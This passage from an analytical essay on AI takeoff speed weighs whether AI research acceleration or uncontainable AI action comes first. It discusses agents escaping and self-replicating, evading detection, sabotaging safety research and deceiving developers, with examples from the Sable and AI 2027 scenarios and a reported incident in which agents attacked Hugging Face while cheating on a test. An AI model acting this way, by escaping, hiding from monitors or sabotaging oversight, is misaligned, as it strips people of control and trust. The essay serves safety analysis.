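In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calculates how long AI needs to climb from one level of capability to another. He uses the same integral as the window formula, with the rate of progress in place of the multiplier. For some growth patterns, the total time is finite even if the climb has no upper limit, so capability would become infinite by a definite date. Ord calls this *singular growth*. The multiplier that doubles with every six months of progress is an example, since AI would cross a gap of any size in less than nine months.

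Ord thinks singular growth is less likely than the usual equations imply, because they treat progress as continuous. In practice a developer has to build one AI system before it can help build the next, and the time each round of this loop takes is the *generation time*. He compares the loop to feedback between a loudspeaker and a microphone. The howl rises in steps, one each time the sound travels from speaker to microphone, though it seems to rise smoothly. At a distance of 30 metres each step lasts about a tenth of a second, while for AI the steps may last months.

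Ord proves that singular growth requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. If every generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite period. But if training and testing a new system always takes at least a week, only finitely many do, however large the improvement in each generation. He therefore expects growth to begin at the human pace, speed up as machines take over and generations get shorter, settle at a much faster rate, and finally level off.

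This removes the infinities but gives little reassurance about warning time, and a long generation time could even shorten it. Suppose progress runs at ten times the human pace and each generation takes three months. Each new model is then 30 months of human-pace progress ahead of its predecessor, which is more than the 24-month gap between the two danger thresholds. A developer could go straight from a model that has crossed neither threshold to one that has crossed both. The formula would still give a window of 2.4 months, but there would be no model in between to catch. Ord himself warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from moderately powerful systems.

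A developer can avoid this by taking smaller steps, for example by training a model in many short rounds and testing each version. Ord lists monthly limits on capability gains as one possible restriction. Such limits would slow the developer somewhat, and a rival might not accept the same delay.

People inside a window would also have trouble telling which kind of growth they were in, because a limited stretch of measurements can't settle it. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but would not reach infinity at any finite date, though many people would take the figures as a sign that it would. He suggests that companies report their generation times, since these provide information that growth rates don't.

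He adds that AI could become dangerous without any exotic growth pattern, since a steady tenfold speedup would be enough.

### Why an average window misleads

Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to a window of 24 months and a 70 percent chance to one of 2.4 months. The mean is 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 2.4, or about 8.9 months. The median is 2.4 months.

Nobody in this example expects the mean window of 8.9 months. A safety team that planned around the mean might start a six-month remedy, believing it had almost three months to spare, and it would fail in 70 percent of cases. The mean is the wrong figure for most responses because each extra month of warning isn't worth the same to them. Half a treaty or a half-tested training method may be worth almost nothing.

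Averaging the multipliers first gives 7.3 in this example, which suggests a window of 3.3 months, which is neither the mean nor the median. The same mistake is possible within a single scenario. A multiplier that starts at 1 and doubles with every six months of progress averages about 5.4 over the gap. Dividing 24 by 5.4 gives 4.4 months instead of the correct 8.1, because most of the calendar time passes while the multiplier is still low.

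It is safer to calculate the window separately for each scenario and then find the share of scenarios in which a given response would fit. In the example, a two-month fix fits in every scenario, but a three-month fix fits in only 30 percent. Lengthening the fix from two months to three reduces that share far more than adding any single month between three and 24.

### If safety research speeds up too

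A short window hurts a safety team less if AI also speeds up the team's research. If safety research speeds up tenfold, the same as everything else, the team could do 24 months of research in a 2.4-month window.

If AI multiplies the speed of capabilities research by s(x) and the speed of safety research by q(x), the amount of safety research that fits into the gap is the integral of q(x) / s(x) over the gap, measured in months at the human pace. For a 24-month gap with s at 10 and q at 3, that is 7.2 months of research. With q at 20, it is 48 months, more than the 24 that would fit without acceleration. For a given gap, the amount of safety research therefore depends on the ratio of q to s.

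In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner predicts that most areas of capabilities research will get a tenfold speedup before most areas of safety research. He scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier to automate, combining his own judgments with those of three AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

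Agent scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent, was the easiest area to speed up, scoring 7.35. Alignment theory was the hardest, at 4.04. There is some overlap that the averages don't show, since improving a model's main training run scored 5.37, lower than three of the five safety areas.

Wehner's most important reason is feedback. An agent trying to make training more efficient quickly learns whether it succeeded, and he gives that area 9.12 for the quality of its feedback. Alignment theory gets 1.38, because it is very hard to tell whether a new argument about why a model will behave well is any good. He also thinks capabilities research depends more on engineering and less on new insights, offers companies more money, and suffers less if the AIs doing the research are secretly misaligned. A misaligned system might do excellent work on making its successors cheaper to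 run while hiding its poor work on detecting misalignment.

The main factor favouring safety research is that it needs less computing power, so extra AI labour goes further there. On Wehner's scores and weights, this nearly cancels the advantage that capabilities research gets from better feedback, and the remaining factors put capabilities research ahead. The averages would reverse only if computing power had more than twice the weight he gives it, so the result is reasonably sturdy within his scheme. The scheme is rough, though, and Wehner, who spent about a week on it, asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. His scores also rank the areas without estimating how far apart in time the speedups would come, and a three-week lead would be very different from a two-year lead.

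Commenters disputed several of the scores. One argued that capabilities research needs taste and creativity too, and that its biggest advances, such as the transformer, opened up new approaches. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if more powerful AI came from a new approach of that kind.

Another commenter thought Wehner had made too much of secret misalignment, since the AI researchers may well not be scheming. The commenter saw two quite different futures, one where safety research keeps pace and one where it falls far behind, and argued that an average of the two would describe neither. Wehner replied that he had already given the factor a low weight and that removing it would not change his conclusion, which is correct on his numbers.

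The same critic also argued that once an AI system can do most jobs that take a week, finding out whether a new version is better may itself take weeks. Capabilities researchers would have to find quicker substitutes for such tests, while many safety experiments would still need only minutes or hours. This could slow capabilities research just as AI was becoming very useful to it. But there is also no quick test for the safety question people most want answered, which is whether a system behaves well only because it can't yet seize power.

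The evidence so far fits Wehner's emphasis on feedback. In April 2026 Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem, but people had first set up the problem so that results could be scored. Wehner recommends setting up more safety research this way, and letting safety teams use each new model for a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities.

The dispute over computing power matters for this ratio as well as for r. If scarce computing power slows capabilities research, it will slow alignment theory much less, because alignment theory hardly uses any. So safety research has the best chance of keeping up in the world with the smallest software explosion.

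### What stays at human speed

Even if AI sped up safety research as much as capabilities research, people would have much less time to make decisions. Suppose responding to a misbehaving model takes eight weeks of experiments and two weeks of human review. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster, the response takes 2.8 weeks instead of ten. But if AI progress is also ten times faster, those 2.8 weeks bring as much progress as 28 weeks at the human pace, so the response falls far behind even though it is 3.6 times as fast.

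OpenAI published its detailed account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face 37 days after discovering that its own agents were responsible. If AI sped up its own research tenfold, it would make about a year of human-pace progress in that time. The agents' first notes came 69 days before OpenAI's discovery, and a delay that long would allow about 23 months of human-pace progress before the warning time began.

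Legislation is slower still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. If AI progress sped up tenfold, the same 40 months would bring about 33 years of progress at the earlier pace. Most of the time spent on the Act went to governments and members of parliament working out what they wanted and bargaining over it, so having lawyers draft the text in an afternoon with AI assistants would not have shortened the process much.

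International agreements have the same problem with more parties. In the compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, countries set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. AI advisers might make such negotiations quicker and better informed. But a government still has to decide whether to trust its rivals, and a rival's AI adviser is unlikely to reassure it.

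The physical world adds further delays. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. They expect attack and defence to stay closer together in computing, where both sides can move at the speed of AI, although an organisation's own procedures may still slow down its defenders.

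Chan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should prepare before an intelligence explosion and carry out those preparations as evidence arrives. A regulator that already has the legal power to halt a training run might need days to use it, but passing such a law after the warning could take years. Companies could likewise decide in advance which findings would make them stop and who has the authority to give the order. In a ten-week window, institutions may have time for little beyond using such measures. These measures work best against dangers that somebody has already thought of. If an AI misbehaved in an unfamiliar way, people would still argue over whether its behavior met the written conditions.

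## The case that uncontainable action comes first

People would have the most time to respond if AI systems became hard to stop while research still ran at roughly human speed, and if somebody caught them misbehaving well before that. Anyone who expects this order has to explain how an AI system could defeat its developers before it could do much of their research. The argument has three premises:

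1. Escaping control takes a narrower set of skills than speeding up research. An agent has to hack, copy itself and act in large numbers, and it can do all of that without an original idea.
2. AI systems are further ahead in those narrow skills than in the broad ones that research requires.
3. Research has brakes that escape doesn't. Experiments use scarce computing power, training runs take months, and somebody has to judge which ideas are worth trying.

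The conclusion can hold even if its premises are somewhat weak. If a shortage of computing power kept AI research from speeding up at all, AI systems could be slow to learn hacking and still become uncontainable first.

### Getting out and staying out

To run a copy of itself on a rented server, an agent has to find a password, move a very large file and start a program. Each step either works or fails, and if a thousand copies try, only one has to succeed. Research is harder for an agent with uneven abilities, because the tasks it does badly delay the ones it does well. Such an agent might therefore escape from a laboratory long before it could run the laboratory's research.

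In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a question on the forum LessWrong, KvmanThinking (2025) argues that takeover should come before self-improvement. An AI that alters its own weights risks ending up with goals it would have rejected before the change. To avoid this, it would need so much insight into its own mind that it could already take over the world.

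Fear of a changed successor might delay an AI that works for itself, but acceleration onset needs only agents that do as their developers ask. In the replies, one commenter imagined a hundred agents, 99 of which refuse to build a stronger successor because of this fear, and concluded that the hundredth would build it. The same commenter added that an agent asked to make a piece of code run faster will usually just do it, without asking whether the code might train a rival. Another noted that if AI systems become able to improve AI, their makers will have them do it.

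The stronger objection to the first premise is that staying free is harder than getting out. A thousand attempts help only if nobody notices the 999 failures. Many copies are also easier to notice, because they use a lot of hardware and leave a lot of traces. To stay hidden, an agent has to judge how much activity it can risk, which takes the strategic judgment and stealth that METR found weak in the spring of 2026.

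Tests of self-copying show a similar imbalance. The AI Security Institute's RepliBench benchmark tests the skills an AI would need to replicate. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, models still could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing, and agents lost track of long tasks, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes models that hacked and self-replicated in tests, but notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware.

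Newer models have probably surpassed some of these results, but no public test has shown a frontier model keeping its foothold while people tried to remove it.

Defenders also have AI, and they own the computers, can read the records on them and can set one model to watch another. These advantages help only if defenders use them, and OpenAI left its July tests unmonitored. A developer might also use the same model as both agent and monitor, and a monitor that shares the aims of the agents it watches is useless.

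So the first premise is right about agents escaping containment but much weaker about their staying out. Poor judgment about what to attempt also holds agents back in research, so if that judgment improved, they might get better at staying out and at research at the same time.

### How far ahead hacking is

Chan and colleagues say AI could become superhuman in narrow domains, such as cyber operations and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general. They see this as a reason for hope because society would have more time to respond. A model that was superhuman only at proving theorems would leave its developer's safeguards intact, but superhuman hacking is less reassuring because computer security is a large part of what contains an AI.

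AI models have recently become much better at hacking. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 percent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. On a separate test, in which a model has to plan a whole attack and recover from its own mistakes, the average rose from 27 to 59 percent. Neither model solved a challenge from the top category, Elite.

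These percentages can't be compared directly with success rates in research, because the difficulty of each test depends on its designer. Quick feedback is a better reason to expect hacking ability to come first, but much of AI research offers it too. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reasons from AI's progress on problems with checkable answers to its likely progress in AI research. He now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. If hacking ability comes first because hacking has checkable answers, the ability to do a large part of AI research may follow soon after.

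The most common objection to the hacking evidence is that testers remove the defenders and the safeguards. The missing defenders matter more for containment, though an AI's speed can make up for some lack of stealth.

Suppose a security team has a 5 percent chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to compromise the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, so it would have an 11 percent chance of going unnoticed for that long. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, which would raise the chance to 45 percent even if it were no better at hiding. The 5 percent is invented, and a model might have to work more slowly to avoid detection on a monitored network. Still, a newer model could be meaningfully harder to catch even if its stealth test score barely changes.

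The evidence therefore supports the second premise as it applies to breaking in. It is much less informative about a contest with people who are fighting back, which is what containment depends on.

### Computing power as a brake

An agent trying to escape needs enough hardware to run on, while a laboratory trying to improve its models needs much more. Cunningham and colleagues list four possible shortages: human labour for tasks that agents can't do, and computing power for experiments, running the agents and training new models.

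How much a shortage of computing power slows research depends on how well extra labour can make up for it. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, a large number of AI researchers can make up for the shortage by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu consider a case where AI can completely replace human researchers while the supply of computing power stays fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, a software explosion requires each algorithmic improvement to make the next one easier, by enough that a fixed staff of humans could set off an explosion without AI. They find this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

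The elasticity estimates come from two analyses of the same 27 company-years of data on how AI companies reacted as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

| What researchers combine with labour | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | If wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of computing, companies use about 28 percent more computing power per employee |
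| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0 | Extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments |

The two estimates differ because the price of a unit of computing fell sharply relative to wages, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither result is secure. If the first analysis were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The second analysis has a worse problem with its data. Companies don't publish what they spend on research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training spending, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, so the data provide little evidence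 about the effect of changing that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

### Small experiments

The main reply is that researchers don't need near-frontier experiments if small ones predict their results. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full run.

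But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed discount makes no difference to whether an explosion happens. Running a thousand times as many experiments raises the ceiling on progress but doesn't remove it. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI keeps getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. A one-off improvement could still matter a lot for acceleration onset, because a high enough ceiling would leave room for a multiplier of 10.

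Some ideas also look useless at small scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, gives two examples, the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Both help only in large models, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might have discarded them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated AI research with computing power and human labour held fixed, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the runs. AI seems to be taking over new research tasks fast enough for this to happen. The main unknown is how quickly AI gets more research out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, which accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result.

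Weak research judgment also limits how much AI can speed up its own research. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

Despite this, Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress by October 2026, by METR's estimate. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of exactly zero, unless the company's experiments also came to need much less compute or became much more numerous. But the more labour a laboratory has, the more of its time it spends waiting for hardware, so a constraint that barely affects a doubling of pace could delay a tenfold increase by years.

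### Points of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) made a similar argument about the economy. He defined the *point of no return* as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Certain AI capabilities would bring about that day after some delay, and certain capabilities would speed up economic growth after some delay. He saw no reason to expect the two events together unless both the capabilities and the delays were similar. He thought the point of no return was reasonably likely to come first, but allowed that it might come years after growth sped up.

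His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth really picked up around 1850. He cautioned against relying heavily on the analogy.

Most of his reasons for a slow economy don't apply to a laboratory.

| Why economic growth might lag | Does research lag for the same reason? |
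|---|---|
| Companies have to design products and build factories | No, most AI research happens on computers the developer already has |
| New firms have to displace old ones and get past regulators | Hardly, since a developer can put a new model to work at once |
| AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces | Partly, since research needs many copies and one costly AI might be enough to steer a political faction |
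| Governments or companies keep the best AI to themselves | No, because a secret model can still speed up research where it is |
| Taking power needs different skills from ordinary work | Yes, as far as the skills really differ |

One of his scenarios supports the opposite order, in which research accelerates first. In this research "sonic boom", AI tools improve research tools so quickly that something dangerous arrives, and the point of no return passes, before the economy has had time to grow in response.

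Kokotajlo's point of no return also differs from the uncontainable-action threshold. An unaligned AI might persuade its developers that a defective safety method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. People could then lose control of the future because nobody wanted to switch the AI off, even though doing so would still be easy. Kokotajlo shows that the economy is a poor warning sign and identifies a danger that doesn't require the AI to escape. But his argument only modestly supports the idea that uncontainable action will come before research acceleration.

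### Sable

In the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the AI escapes well before it improves itself. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which reasons in strings of numbers instead of English. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on mathematical problems. During the night, Sable develops new ways of thinking that Galvanic's alarms don't detect, and it realises that it could accomplish more if it escaped. It shapes its own reasoning so that the next day's training will strengthen its plan.

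Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies running on their networks steal the model's weights and obtain 2,000 graphics processors. Sable tries to improve itself only after this, and it fails for much the same reason KvmanThinking gave. Training would change its goals, and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. Over the following months it gathers money and influence, sabotages rival laboratories and prepares a pandemic. Three years after its creation it understands its own workings, improves itself repeatedly and becomes superintelligent.

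The order is therefore escape, then a mostly successful takeover, then self-improvement. Bostrom's scenario puts self-improvement before escape. People get no useful warning in either scenario.

Sable's late self-improvement doesn't show that it lacked the ability to speed up research. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes on a video retelling, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much as Sable does in that one night. It also quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports the claim that even an AI as capable as a "moderately genius human" would defeat people, because it could copy itself and work much faster. Many such copies would presumably do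 excellent AI research too.

Acceleration comes late in the story partly because Sable doesn't want to help, which is a separate reason uncontainable action could come first. An AI that could both escape and speed up research, but hid both abilities, would cross the uncontainable-action threshold without starting any acceleration.

The story is fiction, and its authors present only the ending as a prediction. In the retelling, Sable also retrains its own weights, a kind of self-improvement that now comes before the escape.

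### How far the argument gets

The argument is strongest for starting a small rogue deployment, which requires little more than access and inattentive overseers. METR judged this plausible by March 2026, about seven months before AI came close to doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But AI had already sped up progress slightly by March, so even this level of uncontainable action came first only if acceleration means something like a doubling.

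At Anthropic, at least, AI had probably doubled the speed of its own research before agents could survive the developer's investigation. Nobody has shown that agents can do this, though they could still manage it before AI speeds up research tenfold.

The argument is still most likely to be right about AI agents surviving outside the developer's computers. Agents already have much of the hacking skill this requires, and they could plausibly acquire the rest while a shortage of computing power held AI progress below ten times the human pace. If the shortage slowed progress only a little, they might have only months to do so before progress reached that pace.

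The premises give little reason to think that AI could overpower society before it speeds up its own research. The ability to break into computers isn't enough to run an economy or win a war, and the broader abilities that might be enough would almost certainly speed up research as well.

### A threshold that nobody sees

Even if AI systems became uncontainable while research was still slow, people might not notice, so the extra time would help only those who had already seen a reason to act.

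Misbehavior by weaker systems may provide such a reason, but Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, doubt that people would use it well. They contrast AI companies with NASA, which traced the Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They argue that when an AI does something strange, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without learning what caused it. They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, laboratories might conclude that they should hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics.

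OpenAI did better than this after the July attack by tracing some of the agents' behaviour to rewards they had received in training. But its explanation was about agents trying to pass a test, and a remedy for that might do nothing to stop a system waiting for a chance to escape.

A developer could test for the threshold directly by hiding a model in its own network, instructing it to survive there, and having staff try to find and remove it. METR's exercise at Anthropic, in which a researcher played a misbehaving model, tested whether monitoring software would notice the misbehavior, but not whether the company could remove an intruder that resisted.

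## The case that research acceleration comes first

Several well-known forecasters expect AI to speed up its own research before it can defeat people trying to stop it. They reason that developers will use their systems for AI R&D before almost anything else, and that automating even part of this work makes progress faster. Beating determined opponents takes broader and more reliable skills, which should arrive later. In that case, progress would already be faster as AI neared the uncontainable-action threshold, and a gap that looked like two years might last only months.

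### Why developers start with their own work

Companies may well automate AI R&D before most other jobs, according to Chan and colleagues. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A company that automated it would gain a major advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else does, and have better data on it.

Financial incentives also favor research acceleration coming first. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI used about a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. He imagined that once AI could automate research, a company might use a fifth to run its AI researchers, three fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, leaving almost nothing for customers. Those who remained would pay much more,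 so a software firm that had handed its coding to agents might have to hire programmers again.

But research is harder to check than this suggests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Greenblatt, April 2026; SWE means software engineering) reports that agents given very large jobs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work for a person on two software projects. On an AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. The agents could easily check their results in all three cases, but people had already optimised the research problem well, so further gains required good ideas and judgment about which to pursue. Most AI R&D is even harder to check, because testing an idea usually requires expensive experiments or a good deal of judgment.

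Greenblatt also found agents quite good at hacking without help. If ease of checking decided the order, hacking would probably come first. A better reason to expect research acceleration to come first is that developers want it and are paying for it, whereas no developer wants a model that can hide from its own security team. A developer may get one anyway, since training for one purpose can produce unintended skills. For example, the persistence and teamwork that OpenAI had trained into its research model helped the July agents break into Hugging Face.

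### How much speed partial automation gives

AI can speed up research without doing all of it, as METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests. Greenblatt thinks this is possible because a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed up progress a great deal.

A sceptic can reply that the real gain is small, as METR's lowest figure, 1.1, suggests. In April Greenblatt himself expected agents that excelled only at easily checked tasks to give a moderate speedup, after which companies would quickly hit some other limit. Lorica still considers the doubling significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check that finding because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

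In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says AI is much closer to automating AI R&D than he had realised, because a moderate rise in model capability has recently produced a large rise in research labour. He is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating once AI R&D is automated. He thinks the recent gains rule out the most pessimistic claims about hardware shortages, but not a shortage that takes effect later.

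He also points out that doubting AI's contribution doesn't make an intelligence explosion look less likely. If progress has sped up and AI isn't the reason, each unit of research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, which would also make a self-reinforcing acceleration easier. The remaining objection is that progress hasn't sped up much at all, and METR's lowest figure is almost consistent with that.

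### Why winning a fight should come later

In April, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that take a person years or even decades. He expected it to succeed 90 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person hours or days at most.

A research team can work with unreliable AI agents. If half of the agents' programs fail their tests, the team keeps the other half. An agent hiding from a security team has less room for error, since one mistake may expose it. Suppose an escape takes 20 steps and the agent has a 95 percent chance of completing each one unnoticed. Its chance of completing all 20 unnoticed is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance rises to 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an agent could be very useful for research and still be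 likely to get caught if it tried to escape.

METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for accelerated research. This fits the view that research acceleration comes before dangerous misalignment.

However, an AI that works inside a developer may not need to escape. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt described a company that has handed its research to AI systems and is still trying to oversee them. The systems write so much code so quickly that they could run a rogue deployment on the company's own computers. They could also tamper with their successors' training to make the new models loyal to them, and mislead staff even about which programs had run.

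He thinks the most plausible takeover story is one in which people give the AI systems everything they need. The systems sabotage the experiments that would reveal their aims, but otherwise behave well. Medicine and industry advance, and nobody sees a reason to attempt a shutdown. This requires patience and skilled deception, but very little hacking.

Chan and colleagues describe a similar danger in less dramatic terms. As people do less of the research, they lose opportunities to spot problems and the expertise to recognize them.

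This possibility shortens the gap between research acceleration and AI actions that humans can't contain, but it hardly changes which comes first. A company will hand over most of its research only to AI systems that are good at it, and those systems would already be speeding it up.

How long the gap lasts depends partly on how much thinking helps in a takeover, which Greenblatt calls a big source of disagreement. If a huge number of very clever AI systems could quickly invent decisive weapons, the gap might last months. If they needed factories and robots, it could last years. In another of his scenarios, the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete, and the robots then seize power. The AI systems wouldn't need to be very superhuman to do this, but they would have to wait for people to build the robots.

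### Greenblatt's two years

In January 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that by January 2027 AI would help AI R&D as much as having every employee work ten times faster, and a 50 percent chance that it would do so by January 2030. He expected AI to be able to do virtually all remote work a median of 1.5 years later, and to be capable enough for an immediate takeover to be very plausible after a median of two years if nobody took countermeasures.

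If AI did the work of nine tenths of the research staff, labour would increase tenfold, but progress would speed up by less because experiments and training runs still need computing power. Under the formula in his later Redwood Research post on Anthropic's staff poll, ten times the labour makes research 10 to the power 0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast, and overall progress about 2.7 times as fast. Two calendar years would then contain 5.4 years of human-pace progress, compared with 20 if progress were ten times as fast. The multiplier would also rise during the two years, so 5.4 is a minimum if the formula is right.

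His dates have since moved in both directions.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tenfold labour by January 2030 (median) |
| A later note | The median one to two years later than that |
| 2025 interview | AI able to largely automate an AI company: 25 percent within four years, about 50 percent within eight |
| April 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028: just under 30 percent, up from about 15 |

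Progress in 2025 was one reason for caution. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, but he had seen none of the very large jumps he had thought possible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) That November, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected AI to make research engineering perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, but several models then beat his expectations in a row.

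The April 2026 post contains his most recent full set of dates. His median for AI R&D parity, when a leading company would lose more by giving up AI than by firing its human researchers, is early 2031. His median for parity in running the whole AI supply chain and winning wars is late 2034. Cotra's medians are early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production, which doesn't include war. Both expect AI to reach parity in research years before it reaches the broader kind of parity they forecast.

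However, subtracting one median date from another overstates the wait between them. Suppose AI takes 1, 2 or 6 years to reach research parity, then another 1, 2 or 6 years to become able to win wars, with each duration equally likely at both stages. The median dates are year 2 for research parity and year 7 for winning wars, which are five years apart, but the median gap is only two years. A long delay at either stage postpones the second date, so the medians are further apart than the typical gap.

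Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for AI that beats top human experts in every important field of research are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the wait between them is about 1.75 years. If research parity came as early as mid-2028, he would expect an even shorter wait. A government that planned its response by subtracting the published medians could therefore expect about twice as much time as Greenblatt does.

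These dates also predate METR's estimate for Anthropic. By the time of that estimate, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a labour uplift of about 12, according to Cotra. Greenblatt originally judged the milestone by what credible people inside the companies say, so AI may have reached it in autumn 2026. Adding his two-year median would make takeover plausible by late 2028. But by his formula, a progress multiplier of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of only about 3.7, well below ten.

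Even that would be a large change for him. In April he wrote that if he became convinced that Anthropic's staff were working four times as fast, his median estimate of the time until research parity would fall from five years to about two and a half. A similar figure six months later is less surprising, but it still supports the shorter estimate.

### The detection episode in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which research acceleration comes first, set mostly in a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-3 becomes a superhuman programmer and makes the company's algorithmic progress about four times as fast. Agent-3 also flatters users and covers up its failures, which staff consider manageable.

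By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. It runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Because experiments need scarce computing power, the copies together make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster.

Agent-4 then comes under suspicion. OpenBrain has asked it to help align its successor, but Agent-4 secretly intends to make the successor loyal to itself. Researchers notice that its safety work improves when they add random noise to its network, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools for reading its internal activity show that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending, OpenBrain applies quick fixes and carries on, and Agent-4 has built its successor by November. In the other, OpenBrain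 slows down.

Serious misalignment is therefore recognized when algorithmic progress is already about 50 times as fast as usual. If two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress is about 34 times as fast as usual. A gap of 24 months of progress at the human pace would then last about three weeks.

Real events have gone better than the story so far. When OpenAI and outside investigators explained the July 2026 attack, AI had probably not yet doubled the pace of progress even at Anthropic. But the July agents were cheating on a test, which is closer to what Agent-3 did than to what Agent-4 did. Nobody has caught a real system sabotaging safety research to protect its long-term aims. If that kind of misalignment first appears in systems as capable as Agent-4, people could still discover it during a compressed phase, as in the story.

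In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. They all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

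Paul Christiano argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, which in his sense could still be fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

### If AI stays near human level for years

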